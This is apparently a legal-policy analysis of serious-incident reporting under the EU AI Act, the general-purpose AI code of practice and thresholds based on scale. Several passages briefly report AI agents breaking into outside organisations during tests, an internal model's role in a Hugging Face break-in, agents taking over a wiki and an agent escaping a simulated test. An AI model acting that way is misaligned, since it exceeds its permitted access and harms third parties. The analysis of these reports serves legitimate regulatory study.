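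Article 73(11) sets no minimum scale for notifying the Commission. National authorities must immediately notify it of "any serious incident", so they should report one wrongly treated patient in Malta just as they would a failure in ten countries. The paragraph refers to the procedure in Article 20 of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, which normally concerns product measures with effects beyond one state. The word "any" suggests that the AI Act uses this procedure without that condition. It is less clear what the Commission should do next, because the draft has only a one-line note about informing other authorities and an "Alert System" where it should explain the Commission's role.

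*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI omnibus, changed where providers of some of the most widely used high-risk systems report serious incidents. They report to the AI Office if it supervises their system. The systems it supervises are mostly those built on the provider's own general-purpose model and those that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. The AI Office must promptly forward the relevant information to the authority in the state where the provider or its legal representative is based.

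That authority need not be in a state where anyone was harmed. If an American company has its representative in Ireland and its system injures people in Portugal, the new rule guarantees that Ireland will be notified, but not Portugal. Portugal may well learn of the incident through general cooperation between authorities, but a provider of an ordinary high-risk system would have had to report to Portugal directly. On its face, the rule therefore gives affected states less assurance that they will be notified about incidents involving the systems likely to have the widest reach.

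### Does a widespread infringement create a duty to report?

The AI Act has a cross-border category of its own. Article 3(61) defines a widespread infringement as "any act or omission contrary to Union law protecting the interest of individuals", and then describes two forms of it:

- (a) It "has harmed or is likely to harm the collective interests of individuals" who live in "at least two Member States other than the Member State in which" one of three things is true: the act or omission "originated or took place" there, the provider or its authorised representative "is located or established" there, or the deployer "is established" there and committed the infringement.
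- (b) It "has caused, causes or is likely to cause harm" to those collective interests and "has common features", which include "the same unlawful practice or the same interest being infringed". It must also be "occurring concurrently" and be "committed by the same operator, in at least three Member States".

The text puts neither "and" nor "or" between (a) and (b). They are most likely alternatives, because (b) covers a practice that takes place in every affected country at once, which (a) handles badly. The draft explains collective interests as those a group shares, and gives environmental protection, public health and the functioning of democratic institutions as examples.

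This test is harder to meet than the one in NIS2. If a Belgian provider's system harms people in Belgium and Luxembourg, two states are affected, which is enough for a large-scale incident if the impact is significant. But neither form of widespread infringement fits, because only Luxembourg is outside the provider's home state and no third state is affected. If the provider were based in Ireland and its conduct originated there, the same harm in the same two countries would meet (a). The outcome therefore depends partly on where the provider has its office, which has little to do with the severity of the harm.

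Article 73(3) sets a two-day limit for reporting "in the event of a widespread infringement or a serious incident" of the infrastructure kind. The European Commission's draft explicitly excludes an event that is only a widespread infringement. The rest of the provision supports this reading, because it is an exception to the paragraph on deadlines and speeds up "the report referred to in paragraph 1", which concerns serious incidents alone. However, the "or" might suggest that a widespread infringement is reportable even when it is not a serious incident, and an earlier paragraph of the draft seems consistent with that broader reading, since it applies the duty to "serious incidents and widespread infringements".

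The narrower view is better, but a separate duty to report widespread infringements would have caught some dangerous practices before anyone suffered, because the definition includes conduct that is merely "likely" to cause harm. On the Commission's reading, a provider that discovers such a practice in eight countries can wait to report it until it leads to one of the four harms.

Article 73 uses cross-border reach only to shorten a deadline, which none of the three proposals (replacement, addition and escalation) does. Under Article 73, the provider still has to judge reach within two days, which is difficult, but a wrong guess results in a late report. If reach were the reporting threshold itself, the provider might not report the incident at all.

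### Systems that report only rights infringements

The EU already had incident-reporting laws for several sectors before it wrote the AI Act, and Article 73(9) is meant to avoid duplicate reports. It covers the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and the operation of critical infrastructure. If other EU law already requires equivalent reports from a provider, the AI Act requires that provider to report only infringements of fundamental-rights obligations. Article 73(10) applies the same limit to AI in medical devices.

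In its draft, the European Commission treats the reporting rules in three other laws as equivalent to those in the AI Act: NIS2; the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, which gives operators of essential services 24 hours to notify a significant disruption; and the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which requires financial firms to report major computer failures. The Commission concludes that incidents involving AI systems used in digital infrastructure, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity must be reported under the AI Act only if they infringe rights.

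If that is correct, the infrastructure category in Article 3(49)(b) hardly applies to the systems most likely to disrupt infrastructure. A grid-balancing system could destroy a substation without its provider having to report it under the AI Act. But if a similar system used a proxy for household income to decide where to cut power, so that poor districts lost it first, the provider would have to report it. The second example comes from the Commission's draft, which also includes software that delays pipe repairs in certain neighbourhoods and an insurance tool that infers genetic risks from pharmacy purchases.

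The draft arguably stretches the exemption. Article 73(9) depends on whether the provider of the AI system has equivalent duties, whereas NIS2 and the resilience directive mainly bind the operator, such as the power company. A small firm that sells software to that company may have no duty under either law, so under the wording of Article 73(9) it would still have to report an irreversible disruption. Similarly, under another part of the draft, a provider should treat an irreversible disruption caused by its AI as a serious incident if it learns that a customer has filed a NIS2 report about it. A provider could therefore cite the draft to argue either for or against reporting. The Commission has promised to clarify the overlap later and asked for feedback on it in the consultation.

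The exemption also makes the "large scale" condition much more important. For AI in medical devices, and on the draft's reading for much of infrastructure and finance, only rights infringements would still have to be reported under the AI Act, and they are the only category for which the Commission requires large scale. In those sectors the EU would already be using a form of the scale threshold, though apparently based on the number of people affected rather than the number of member states. The welfare case should still be reportable because thousands of families lost benefits, even if the agency belongs to a central government that also reports under NIS2.

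The rules for other products depend on which list they are on. Makers of lifts and toys with high-risk AI may have to report the same incident under both the AI Act and product law. AI in cars, aircraft and ships falls outside Article 73 because those sectors have their own rules. The draft guidance puts machinery on the same list as lifts and toys, but the European Union has since moved it to the list with cars, so any final guidance will at least have to correct that example. The Commission must write matching requirements, including ones based on Article 73, into machinery law by August 2028.

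### What applies in December 2026

The AI omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the AI Act was due to apply. It postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which cover the classification of high-risk systems, the technical requirements for those systems, and the duties of their providers and deployers. The delay is 16 months for the uses in Annex III and 12 months for AI in regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes.

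Article 73 is outside Chapter III, so it has formally been in force since 2 August 2026, the general starting date under the amended *Article 113*. But it binds only providers of high-risk AI systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Most plausibly, then, no provider has to report under Article 73 yet, though the EU institutions do not appear to have confirmed this inference.

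It is hard to accept that incident reporting applies before the postponed sections do, because those sections contain both the deployer's duty to tell the provider about an incident and the duty to build systems that keep logs. Until they apply, providers would have to report failures that nobody needs to tell them about, often without the records to explain them. Someone could still argue that reporting was not postponed, because the definition of a serious incident has applied since February 2025, anyone can already read Annex III, and legislators could have added incident reporting to the list of postponed provisions.

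| Reporting duty | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Provider of an Annex III system, under Article 73 | Formally in force; probably no effect until 2 December 2027 |
| Provider of AI in products such as medical devices, under Article 73 | Formally in force; probably no effect until 2 August 2028 |
| Deployer of a high-risk system, to the provider and authorities | Postponed to the same two dates |
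| Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, to the AI Office | In application since 2 August 2025 |
| Organisations under NIS2 and similar sector laws | Already in application |

For now, a failure of a recruitment or credit-scoring system can go unreported under the AI Act. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, however, already have a duty to report. Bastians and Herbosch note that OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in.

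Even after 2027, the act will not cover many existing systems. Under Article 111(2), as the European Union amended it, the act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If one unit was sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt while the design stays the same. A bank could therefore buy a credit-scoring product in 2029 that first went on sale in 2027, and its provider might never have to report incidents involving it. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if the design stays the same. If the welfare agency's system went into service today and its design did not change, the duty to report its failures might not begin for more than three years, whatever threshold the EU had chosen by then.

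## What counts as a serious incident for the most capable general-purpose models

The AI Act's reporting duty already applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are roughly the most capable models on the EU market. Article 55(1)(c), as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, requires their providers to keep records of serious incidents and to send the AI Office the relevant facts, along with any steps that could correct the problem. Where appropriate, they must also inform national authorities. Providers must report "without undue delay", but the article does not give a number of days. The European Commission's draft guidance does not clarify the deadline, because it covers only high-risk systems under Article 73 and expressly excludes Article 55.

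### A duty on models, a definition about systems

Article 55 does not define "serious incident", so the definition in Article 3(49), with its four harms, applies here too. But that definition covers an incident or malfunction of an AI *system*, while Article 55 binds companies that provide *models*. A model is the trained network, and a system puts it to use, for example as a chatbot or a coding agent. The difference hardly matters if one company makes both. Suppose instead that a start-up builds a mental-health chatbot on a large lab's model, and the chatbot persuades a user to stop taking his medication, which lands him in hospital. The start-up's system malfunctioned, and it is not obvious from the definition that the lab has anything to report.

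The AI Act's preamble suggests that the reporting duty also covers incidents in other companies' products that use a provider's model. *Recital 115* says a provider should report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". This is probably the better reading, since labs sell access to their models to thousands of other companies, and a duty limited to the labs' own products would leave out much of their models' use.

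The lab may not hear about the hospital case, however. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary rulebook drafted by independent experts, therefore requires companies that sign it to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. Signatories must also tell users and the companies that build on their models how to report problems.

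The mismatch is a bigger problem when someone steals a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. No AI system has failed, and nobody has suffered any of the four harms yet. The theft is therefore hard to call a serious incident under Article 3(49) alone, but the code explicitly covers it.

### Deadlines under the code

Commitment 9 of the code sets fixed time limits for reporting "without undue delay". They start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The code allows delays only in "exceptional circumstances".

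| Type of event | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Most capable models (code) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | No separate category | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |
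| Serious incident that is also a widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate category |

The code mostly copies Article 73, but it adds the cybersecurity tier and omits the shorter deadline for widespread infringements. Under the code, a company therefore has 15 days to report a rights infringement whether it happened in one member state or in all 27.

The first report must give the dates of the incident, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the available evidence. It must also describe the company's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. If the company does not know something yet, it records the gap. It then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report adds an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns the company has noticed. An incident counts as resolved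 once the company has taken corrective measures, so the company has a good deal of control over when the 60 days begin.

The code does not require companies to list the affected member states. They must describe the "victim or affected group", but that description may not reveal where the victims are. A company could therefore comply fully with the code and still leave the AI Office to ask where in the EU the effects occurred, as it has had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic. Adding a field for cross-border impact, as in NIS2 notices, would be an easy improvement and would not change which incidents must be reported.

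According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*, the Commission issued a standard form on 4 November 2025, based on the items in Commitment 9. Oddly, the form has no field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, as the law firm act legal points out in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

Near misses get more attention in the code than in the AI Act, but companies do not have to report them individually. A company must consider them when it identifies a model's risks, and a worrying enough near miss can oblige it to reassess its whole safety framework. If it updates the framework as a result, the AI Office receives the new version within five business days. The company has to include the near miss in an incident report only if it is part of a pattern connected to another, serious incident. The AI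 Office may therefore see that a company has changed its safeguards without learning exactly what went wrong.

### Signatories and everyone else

OpenAI signed the code in 2025, according to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026). Meta declined that July, the trade site PPC Land reported. A company that refuses must still report serious incidents, because that duty comes from Article 55 itself. It also has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". In principle it could propose its own deadlines, though the Commission would presumably compare them with those in the code. Even for signatories, following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to its opening page.

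The AI Office promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a few weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

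### Does harm have to come first?

Critics often complain that the AI Act requires a report only after harm has occurred. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, doubt that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in, because it arguably led to none of the four harms. They link to Bastians and Herbosch's analysis in support, but that analysis concludes that the break-in was reportable.

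The complaint is largely right about three of the code's four tiers. In those tiers, the company need only suspect that its model was the cause, but somebody must actually have died, fallen ill or suffered some other listed harm. Under the cybersecurity tier, however, a lab that learns on a Monday that its model has seriously breached a hospital's network has until Saturday to report, even if nobody knows whether the model read any patient files. This gives earlier warning than Article 3(49), because a breach often happens well before anyone can measure its effects.

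The legal basis for this tier is less solid than its wording suggests. The code's glossary gives priority to the AI Act's definitions, and the act defines "serious incident". A company could therefore argue that the five-day limit only determines *when* to report a breach that has led to one of the four harms. However, the code makes the breach itself the trigger and lists breaches alongside deaths and damaged infrastructure. Fischer and Presta also note that the European Commission's guidelines treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. Those guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning of the act, but according to its *General FAQ*, the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A lab that did not report a serious breach would therefore be taking a considerable risk.

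The code does not define a "serious" breach, but EU cyber law could help. Its definition of a large-scale incident is too narrow, because a breach of one hospital can be serious without affecting a second country or exceeding the state's capacity to respond. The NIS2 test for a *significant* incident fits much better because it does not require actual damage.

Companies may also report more than they have to. OpenAI filed a report about agents that took over a German wiki, an event that Hennis finds hard to place under any of the four harms. The code encourages such reporting by recognising that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". But OpenAI was under intense public scrutiny at the time, so its report is weak evidence of what a less closely watched company would do.

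### Scale decides which models carry the duty

Scale does matter under Article 55, but at an earlier stage, when the law picks out the models. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk by three features:

- The risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones.
- It has "a significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
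- It can spread "at scale across the value chain", in other words through the companies that build on a model and on to their customers.

Unlike the large-scale tests in NIS2, this treats the EU market as a whole, so nobody has to count member states or measure a state's capacity to respond. It also concerns what a model *could* do, while the NIS2 tests are based on the effects of a particular incident.

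In practice, the first filter is the act's presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A provider can contest the classification, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would carry these duties. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that the threshold could soon capture hundreds of models, many well behind the frontier. If so, the threshold would reflect the size of a training run more than any risk to the EU market.

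Once a model is in this group, whether its provider must report an event depends on the harm caused. If the model's advice puts one person in Estonia in hospital, the provider probably has to report it within 15 days. Article 55(1)(c) does not require the event to involve a systemic risk, and the code's 15-day tier refers to harm to "a person's health". A provider might still object that a single injury is not a systemic risk, since the code is supposed to be interpreted in light of systemic risk. Article 55 does not apply at all to a smaller model below the threshold, even if its advice puts 1,000 people in ten countries in hospital.

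This weakens the case for the replacement proposal, at least for these models. Replacement would filter for scale twice, because the model would have to be capable of effects across the EU and the failure would have to have already produced large effects. The reason to watch these few models closely is that a fault in one can recur wherever people use it, so waiting for that to happen before requiring a report would defeat much of the purpose.

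### Do the rules cover internal testing?

Some of the most alarming failures happen before release, when a lab tests how well a model can hack. Lawyers disagree about whether Article 55 covers these failures. The AI Office has been questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that broke into outside organisations during tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats this questioning as the first test of the rules. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers say the act's research exemption puts testing outside the regulator's authority.

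IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the exemption appears in two places. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before release, and Article 2(8) excludes such work from the scope of the act. In a Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), Zhang Ying extends the argument with two more definitions. A "provider" is a company that places a model on the market under its own name, and placing it on the market means first making it available in the EU. Under these definitions, an unreleased model is not legally a general-purpose model and the lab is not yet its provider, so Article 55 does not apply. Zhang sees this as a structural gap in a law designed around finished models.

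Several texts, however, imply that the duties begin before release. Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess risks from "development" as well as from market release and use, and Recital 115 refers to incidents caused by development. A company must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model *will* reach the computing threshold, which can be long before anyone outside the company uses it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) go further. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, they define a model's lifecycle as beginning with its first large pre-training run (the long initial phase of training), and treat it as the same model through all later development. The code likewise applies to the "entire model lifecycle", including development before release.

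How convincing this is depends on the model. The exemption covers only work before release, so it does not apply when a lab tests a model it has already released. On the Commission's reading, it should not apply to a new version developed from the same pre-training run either.

A model that the lab plans to release later is a harder case. Suppose it breaks into a company's servers in March and goes on sale in September. If the duties apply throughout the model's lifecycle, the lab must report the breach within five days. If they begin only with release, the lab might not have to tell anyone until September, too late to help contain the damage. The lifecycle reading fits the law's purpose better, but it would require a lab to comply in March with duties that depend on a release it might still cancel.

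The exemption is strongest for models a lab never intends to release, but according to the Commission's FAQ, a model can still count as on the market if the company uses it internally for processes "essential for providing a product or service to third parties", or in ways that affect people's rights in the EU. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that an in-house model is out of scope. This matters because, according to OpenAI's own technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in. Such a model probably meets the Commission's condition if the lab's engineers rely on it to write code for the lab's products, but probably not if the lab only ever puts it through security tests.

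Article 2(8) also has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but regulators may not be able to rely on it when an agent escapes from a simulated test. The act uses that term for planned trials outside the laboratory. The agent reaches the real world by accident, so a lab could reasonably argue that the exception does not cover the escape.

A different reporting threshold would not resolve this dispute. If an unreleased model is outside the act, its provider would not have to report a break-in by the model under Article 55, even one that affected twenty member states. The victims might have to report it under NIS2, but they may have no way of knowing that the intruder was an AI model or whose model it was.

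## The capacity test: does an AI incident exceed what one state can handle?

NIS2 does not define the "capacity to respond" on which the capacity test depends, but in cybersecurity it is fairly clear what that capacity consists of. Every state has a CSIRT, must plan for crises and must identify what it could deploy in one. If that is not enough, it can ask for help from the EU's cybersecurity reserve. Ruohonen and colleagues compare the test to escalation inside a company when a security team cannot control an incident on its own. The comparison works because outside responders isolate infected machines, remove the intruder and restore backups just as local ones do, so a state with too few responders can use more of them.

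More responders may not help fix a faulty AI model. Suppose a hospital's triage software has learned to treat chest pain in women as harmless. The provider can retrain the model, restrict access to it or withdraw it. A government usually can't retrain it, however many engineers it employs, because the provider controls the model and its updates. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, national authorities can inspect a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, request corrective measures and impose penalties. A state can use these powers to put pressure on the provider, but the provider still has to repair the model.

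### What a state could run out of

The capacity test is useless as a filter if "capacity to respond" means the ability to repair the model or the ability to stop the system, because either reading gives nearly the same answer for every incident. Almost every failure of a commercial model would exceed almost every state's ability to repair it, even a chatbot giving the wrong opening hours. Hardly any failure would exceed a state's ability to stop the system, because whoever uses the system can normally switch it off. One exception is a model that anyone can download, since neither its provider nor a government can recall the copies.

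The test does separate incidents if capacity means the ability to deal with the consequences. The welfare agency can switch off its fraud software in a minute, but it could need years to review thousands of decisions, repay the money and help the families who lost their homes. On this reading, the welfare case might exceed the state's capacity. However, that capacity lies mostly with caseworkers, courts and housing offices. The AI authority provides only a small part of it, and the software's provider knows very little about the rest.

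The test fits general-purpose models even less well. Marcelin (2026) points out in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a note from the European Parliament's research service, that the Commission alone enforces the rules for these models, so one state's capacity is an odd measure of how well anyone can deal with the model itself.

The Commission's own capacity is modest. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put its evaluation unit at 36 people days before its enforcement powers began. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cited a New York Times figure from September of about 40 people in the AI Office's safety unit. In November, Uuk also reported that three civil society groups had urged the EU in an open letter to build the capacity to check what providers declare about their own models. If the safety unit could not handle an incident, the EU would have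 no higher AI authority to turn to.

### How ready the national authorities were in 2026

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate two kinds of AI authority: a market surveillance authority and a "notifying" authority, which approves the bodies that check some systems before sale. In June 2026, the Future of Life Institute counted nine states that had designated both, twelve that had got part of the way and six that had designated neither. The Commission's public list of national contact points had only eight entries in March, but it was out of date. In April it still had blanks for Denmark, Finland and Malta, which had all designated their authorities by law.

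The situation improved over the summer. Germany's implementing law took effect on 29 July (Schäfer, *Bundesnetzagentur*). By September, *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) had identified 41 market surveillance authorities across the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. About two thirds of the countries divide the work among existing regulators for areas such as finance and data protection, so even a well-informed outsider may struggle to tell which regulator's capacity counts.

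The Future of Life Institute lists a Danish supervisor in office since August 2025, but B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported a year later that Denmark had not yet named one. The newspaper may have meant a supervisor for the rules that had just begun to apply. A foreign company with only days to judge Denmark's capacity would have to resolve this discrepancy before considering staff numbers.

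Germany has published unusually detailed staffing figures. The Bundesregierung's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the government's bill to implement the AI Act, estimated that the lead authority, the Bundesnetzagentur, needed 33.2 posts for specialist work and 9.8 for support. A Bundestag committee added two more. These 45 posts serve a country of more than 80 million people and cover a test environment for companies as well as supervision. The federal cybersecurity agency was to get another 13. Germany's federal states and their municipalities bear about two thirds of the expected yearly cost of €49 million.

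Some of these posts may be planned but never filled. *Bundesnetzagentur (BNetzA): Aufsicht ohne Aufseher* (Moraht, 2026) reported in August that the government planned no further posts for the agency's work on digital services and platforms, even though the agency had new tasks under the AI Act and other laws. Moraht described the gap between planned staff and calculated need as huge. In October, the government had no concrete plans for the long-term staffing and funding of its AI safety institute, according to the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026).

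Under the AI Act, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 70*, states must give their authorities adequate resources, reassess what they need every year, and report to the Commission on their funding and staff every two years. These reports could eventually support a rough comparison of how well states can supervise AI, but they would be a poor guide to whether a country's hospitals could cope with an AI failure.

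### The same hospital failure in Malta and in Germany

Suppose that in 2028 a faulty update causes one hospital's triage system to rank some heart-attack patients as low priority. Over one weekend, 40 patients wait too long and four of them die. On Monday the hospital switches off the software, goes back to sorting patients by hand and starts recalling 3,000 people the system has assessed since the update. Consider two versions of this incident, one confined to Malta and the other to Germany.

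Malta depends on one main acute hospital. Sorting by hand slows the emergency department, and ambulances queue outside with no other hospital of that size to go to. The doctors who should examine the recalled patients are already working emergency shifts. By Tuesday the health ministry is asking Italy for staff, and the disruption has plausibly exceeded Malta's capacity to respond.

In the German version, the hospital is in the Ruhr, a densely populated region with many other hospitals. Ambulances go to those nearby, and a dozen clinics share the recalled patients. The hospital is severely disrupted for a week, but the disruption clearly does not exceed Germany's capacity.

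The software, the error and the number of deaths are the same in both versions. Under the present rules, the provider would have to report both, either under the AI Act or, if the software counts as a medical device, under the law on devices. If the capacity test replaced the harm test, the provider would have to report only the Maltese failure, since neither version meets the two-state test. That could easily exclude the more useful early warning. If the provider has 200 customers in Germany and one in Malta, reporting the German failure would protect far more patients.

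The size of the affected population doesn't fully explain the difference either. Bremen, one of the German Länder, has more inhabitants than Malta, and under the German bill the Länder supervise AI used by their own public bodies. The same failure at a public hospital in Bremen might overwhelm the Land's own services. It would still not meet the test, because doctors sent from the neighbouring Land of Lower Saxony count as German capacity, whereas doctors sent to Malta from Sicily count as outside help.

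### Who could apply the test in time?

The argument for replacement holds only if whoever must report can tell in time whether a failure has crossed the threshold. The provider of the triage system can probably estimate from error logs and complaints how many patients the system ranked wrongly, but it can't see how many beds are free, how many nurses are off sick or whether the next hospital is accepting ambulances. These conditions change from week to week, so a failure that a hospital could absorb in June might overwhelm it during a flu wave in January.

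The state can find out all of this, but it may not know that there is an AI incident until somebody reports it. Until then, the Maltese health ministry sees only a crowded emergency department and some unexplained deaths. The rule is therefore circular. The provider has to report only if the state cannot cope, but only the state can judge that, and it needs the report to do so. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, conclude more generally that nobody can operate a threshold that depends on data no actor holds. In this case the data exist, but the company and the state each hold half, and they usually combine them through a report.

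A state could avoid this circularity by publishing its limits in advance. Malta, for example, might announce that it can cope with up to 25 delayed emergency patients in a weekend, and the provider would only have to count them. But this would be a harm test, with a different threshold in each of 27 countries. Governments would also be reluctant to tell potential attackers how much it takes to overwhelm their emergency care. They are already cautious about sharing their crisis plans for cyber incidents. Under the Council of the European Union's blueprint, EU-CyCLONe, the network of national cyber crisis authorities, discusses the relevant parts of a state's plan when that state requests it.

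Alternatively, the rule could require a report whenever the provider *suspects* that a state may be unable to cope. This is more workable, but a cautious provider would report nearly everything, and a reluctant one could truthfully say it did not know whether Malta's hospitals, for example, were coping.

Even a provider with perfect information would often report too late under this test. On Saturday the triage error has produced only a handful of odd rankings, and it doesn't exceed Malta's capacity until Tuesday. A report on Saturday could lead other hospitals to reverse the update before anyone there dies.

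### Fewer reports for better-prepared states

Suppose Malta learns from the failure, trains more emergency staff and opens a second triage unit. If the same failure happens again, the hospital copes, so the provider no longer has to report it and Malta loses information because it prepared well. A well-prepared state does need fewer reports for emergency help. But it seems backwards to give it fewer reports to learn from, because a state that has invested in its response is probably also better at investigating causes and warning others.

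At the other extreme, six states had not designated any AI authority by June. If capacity meant that of the AI authority, every AI failure in those states would have exceeded it, and there would have been no designated authority to receive the report.

A government may also be reluctant to admit that it cannot cope. States do ask for help with forest fires through the EU's civil protection mechanism, but they are rarely to blame for the fires. In the welfare case, ministers would have to admit that a system their own agency chose had failed and that they could not repair the damage alone. If the reporting duty depended on that admission, the provider could argue that it had nothing to report while ministers insisted that everything was under control.

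### Where the capacity test is useful

Capacity still matters. Under the Council's blueprint, each state has the primary responsibility for responding to cyber incidents that affect it, so it is natural for others to step in when its own means run out. In the hospital example, the capacity test also correctly separates Malta, which needs outside doctors, from Germany, which does not. The harm test can't make that distinction because four people died in both versions, and neither can counting countries, because each version affects only one.

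Gomez and colleagues give capacity a similar role. They sort incidents into three outcomes: "escalate" for those that need international coordination, "alert" for those that warrant capacity support or information sharing, and "discard" for the rest. None of their eight criteria directly measures what a state can handle, though one is whether containing the incident requires international coordination. Their framework can therefore lead to capacity support without anyone first measuring the state's capacity.

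AI authorities can already get some outside help. A scientific panel of independent experts, which mainly advises the AI Office, can also support national authorities at their request, and the German bill explicitly allows this. National authorities can propose joint investigations with the Commission. They also met in Rome to work on shared methods for evaluating AI systems, according to Malta's data protection commissioner (IDPC), which attended with the MDIA, the country's lead AI authority. The MDIA could use its AI Act powers only from 2 August 2026, so access to others' methods is probably very useful to it.

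But this is mostly slow, expert help, and there seems to be no AI counterpart to the cybersecurity reserve that could arrive within a day. A small state may also need bargaining power more than experts. Malta has roughly 0.1% of the EU's population, so a provider might leave the Maltese market rather than retrain its model. Leaving would be much harder if the Commission or several large states demanded the retraining. Weak bargaining power is therefore one AI-specific gap in a state's capacity that other states can help fill.

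The capacity test should be rejected as a reporting threshold because the provider that has to apply it can't see whether a state can handle the incident. Adding it to the harm test would do less damage but would not help much. The combined test might cover the reversible three-day blackout, but the provider would still have to guess how well the state was coping. It would be simpler to delete the word "irreversible" from the definition.

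The test works much better as an escalation threshold, provided the affected state applies it to itself. Malta should be able to trigger an alert by saying it needs help, without proving that its capacity is exhausted. The main risk is that a state will need help and not ask for it. National authorities must notify the Commission of every serious incident, so the Commission could partly address this risk by offering help unprompted. That only works if companies report incidents based on the harm they cause.

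## The two-state test: does an AI incident affect more than one member state?

The two-state test looks much easier to apply than the capacity test, because a provider can usually find out which countries its customers are in but can't see how many hospital beds are free in Malta. It also fits the idea that the EU should handle problems that cross borders and leave the rest to its members. But the test doesn't measure how many people an incident affects. If a faulty CV filter wrongly rejects 30 applicants in Slovakia and 30 in Slovenia, the incident meets the test, but it wouldn't if the filter wrongly rejected 40,000 in Poland and nobody elsewhere.

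NIS2 requires the impact on each of the two states to be significant but does not define "significant". If 25 victims in a state were enough, an incident would pass the test when the state with the second-highest number of victims had at least 25. Having 40,000 victims in the worst-hit state rather than 25 would not change the result.

### How easily harm crosses a border

For a service that people use all over the EU, almost any harm that happens more than once will cross a border. The probability that two randomly chosen EU residents live in different member states is

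1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p₂₇²),

where each p is one state's share of the EU population. Squaring a share gives the probability that both people live in that state. On Eurostat's figures for January 2025, Germany's share of 18.6% contributes 0.034 to the sum, France 0.023, Italy 0.017, Spain 0.012 and Poland 0.007. The other 22 states together add only 0.008. The sum is 0.101, so two random victims live in different states about 90% of the time. With three victims, the probability that they live in at least two states is 98.6%, and with five it is above 99.9%. Thomas (2026), in *Where in the EU is the population growing the most?*, reports that the EU grew by only 706,000 people in the year to January 2026, to 452 million, so newer figures would hardly change the result.

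The calculation assumes that the service has users in every state in proportion to population, and that the victims' locations are independent of each other. Real services are more concentrated in particular states, but a fault can still have a high chance of harming people in more than one. If 95% of a service's users live in one state and a fault harms 50 users at random, the chance that at least one victim lives elsewhere is 92%.

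Suppose an AI assistant has 50 million users in the EU and gives dangerous medical advice to one in a million of them each day. That makes about 50 victims a day, almost certainly in several states. When Gomez and colleagues tested their framework on real incidents, they found that continuous, worldwide harm left its cross-border criteria "permanently satisfied", which means the criteria can't help an authority choose between such incidents.

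The independence assumption fails badly for systems that one state runs for itself. If a benefits office, police force or court uses a faulty system, nearly all the victims are likely to live in the same country, however many there are. In practice, whether an incident met the test would depend largely on who uses the system. Incidents involving popular consumer services would meet it almost automatically, while those involving governments' own systems seldom would, even though these systems can stop someone's income or send the police to their door.

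### Everything depends on "significant"

A strict definition of "significant" could keep trivial cases out, but the two-state test would depend almost entirely on that definition. If a fault harmed 1,000 people across the EU in proportion to population, about 186 of them would live in Germany, 152 in France and one in Malta.

| Victims needed for a significant impact on a state | States that qualify | Two-state test |
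| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 27 | Met |
| 10 | 19 | Met |
| 100 | 4 | Met |
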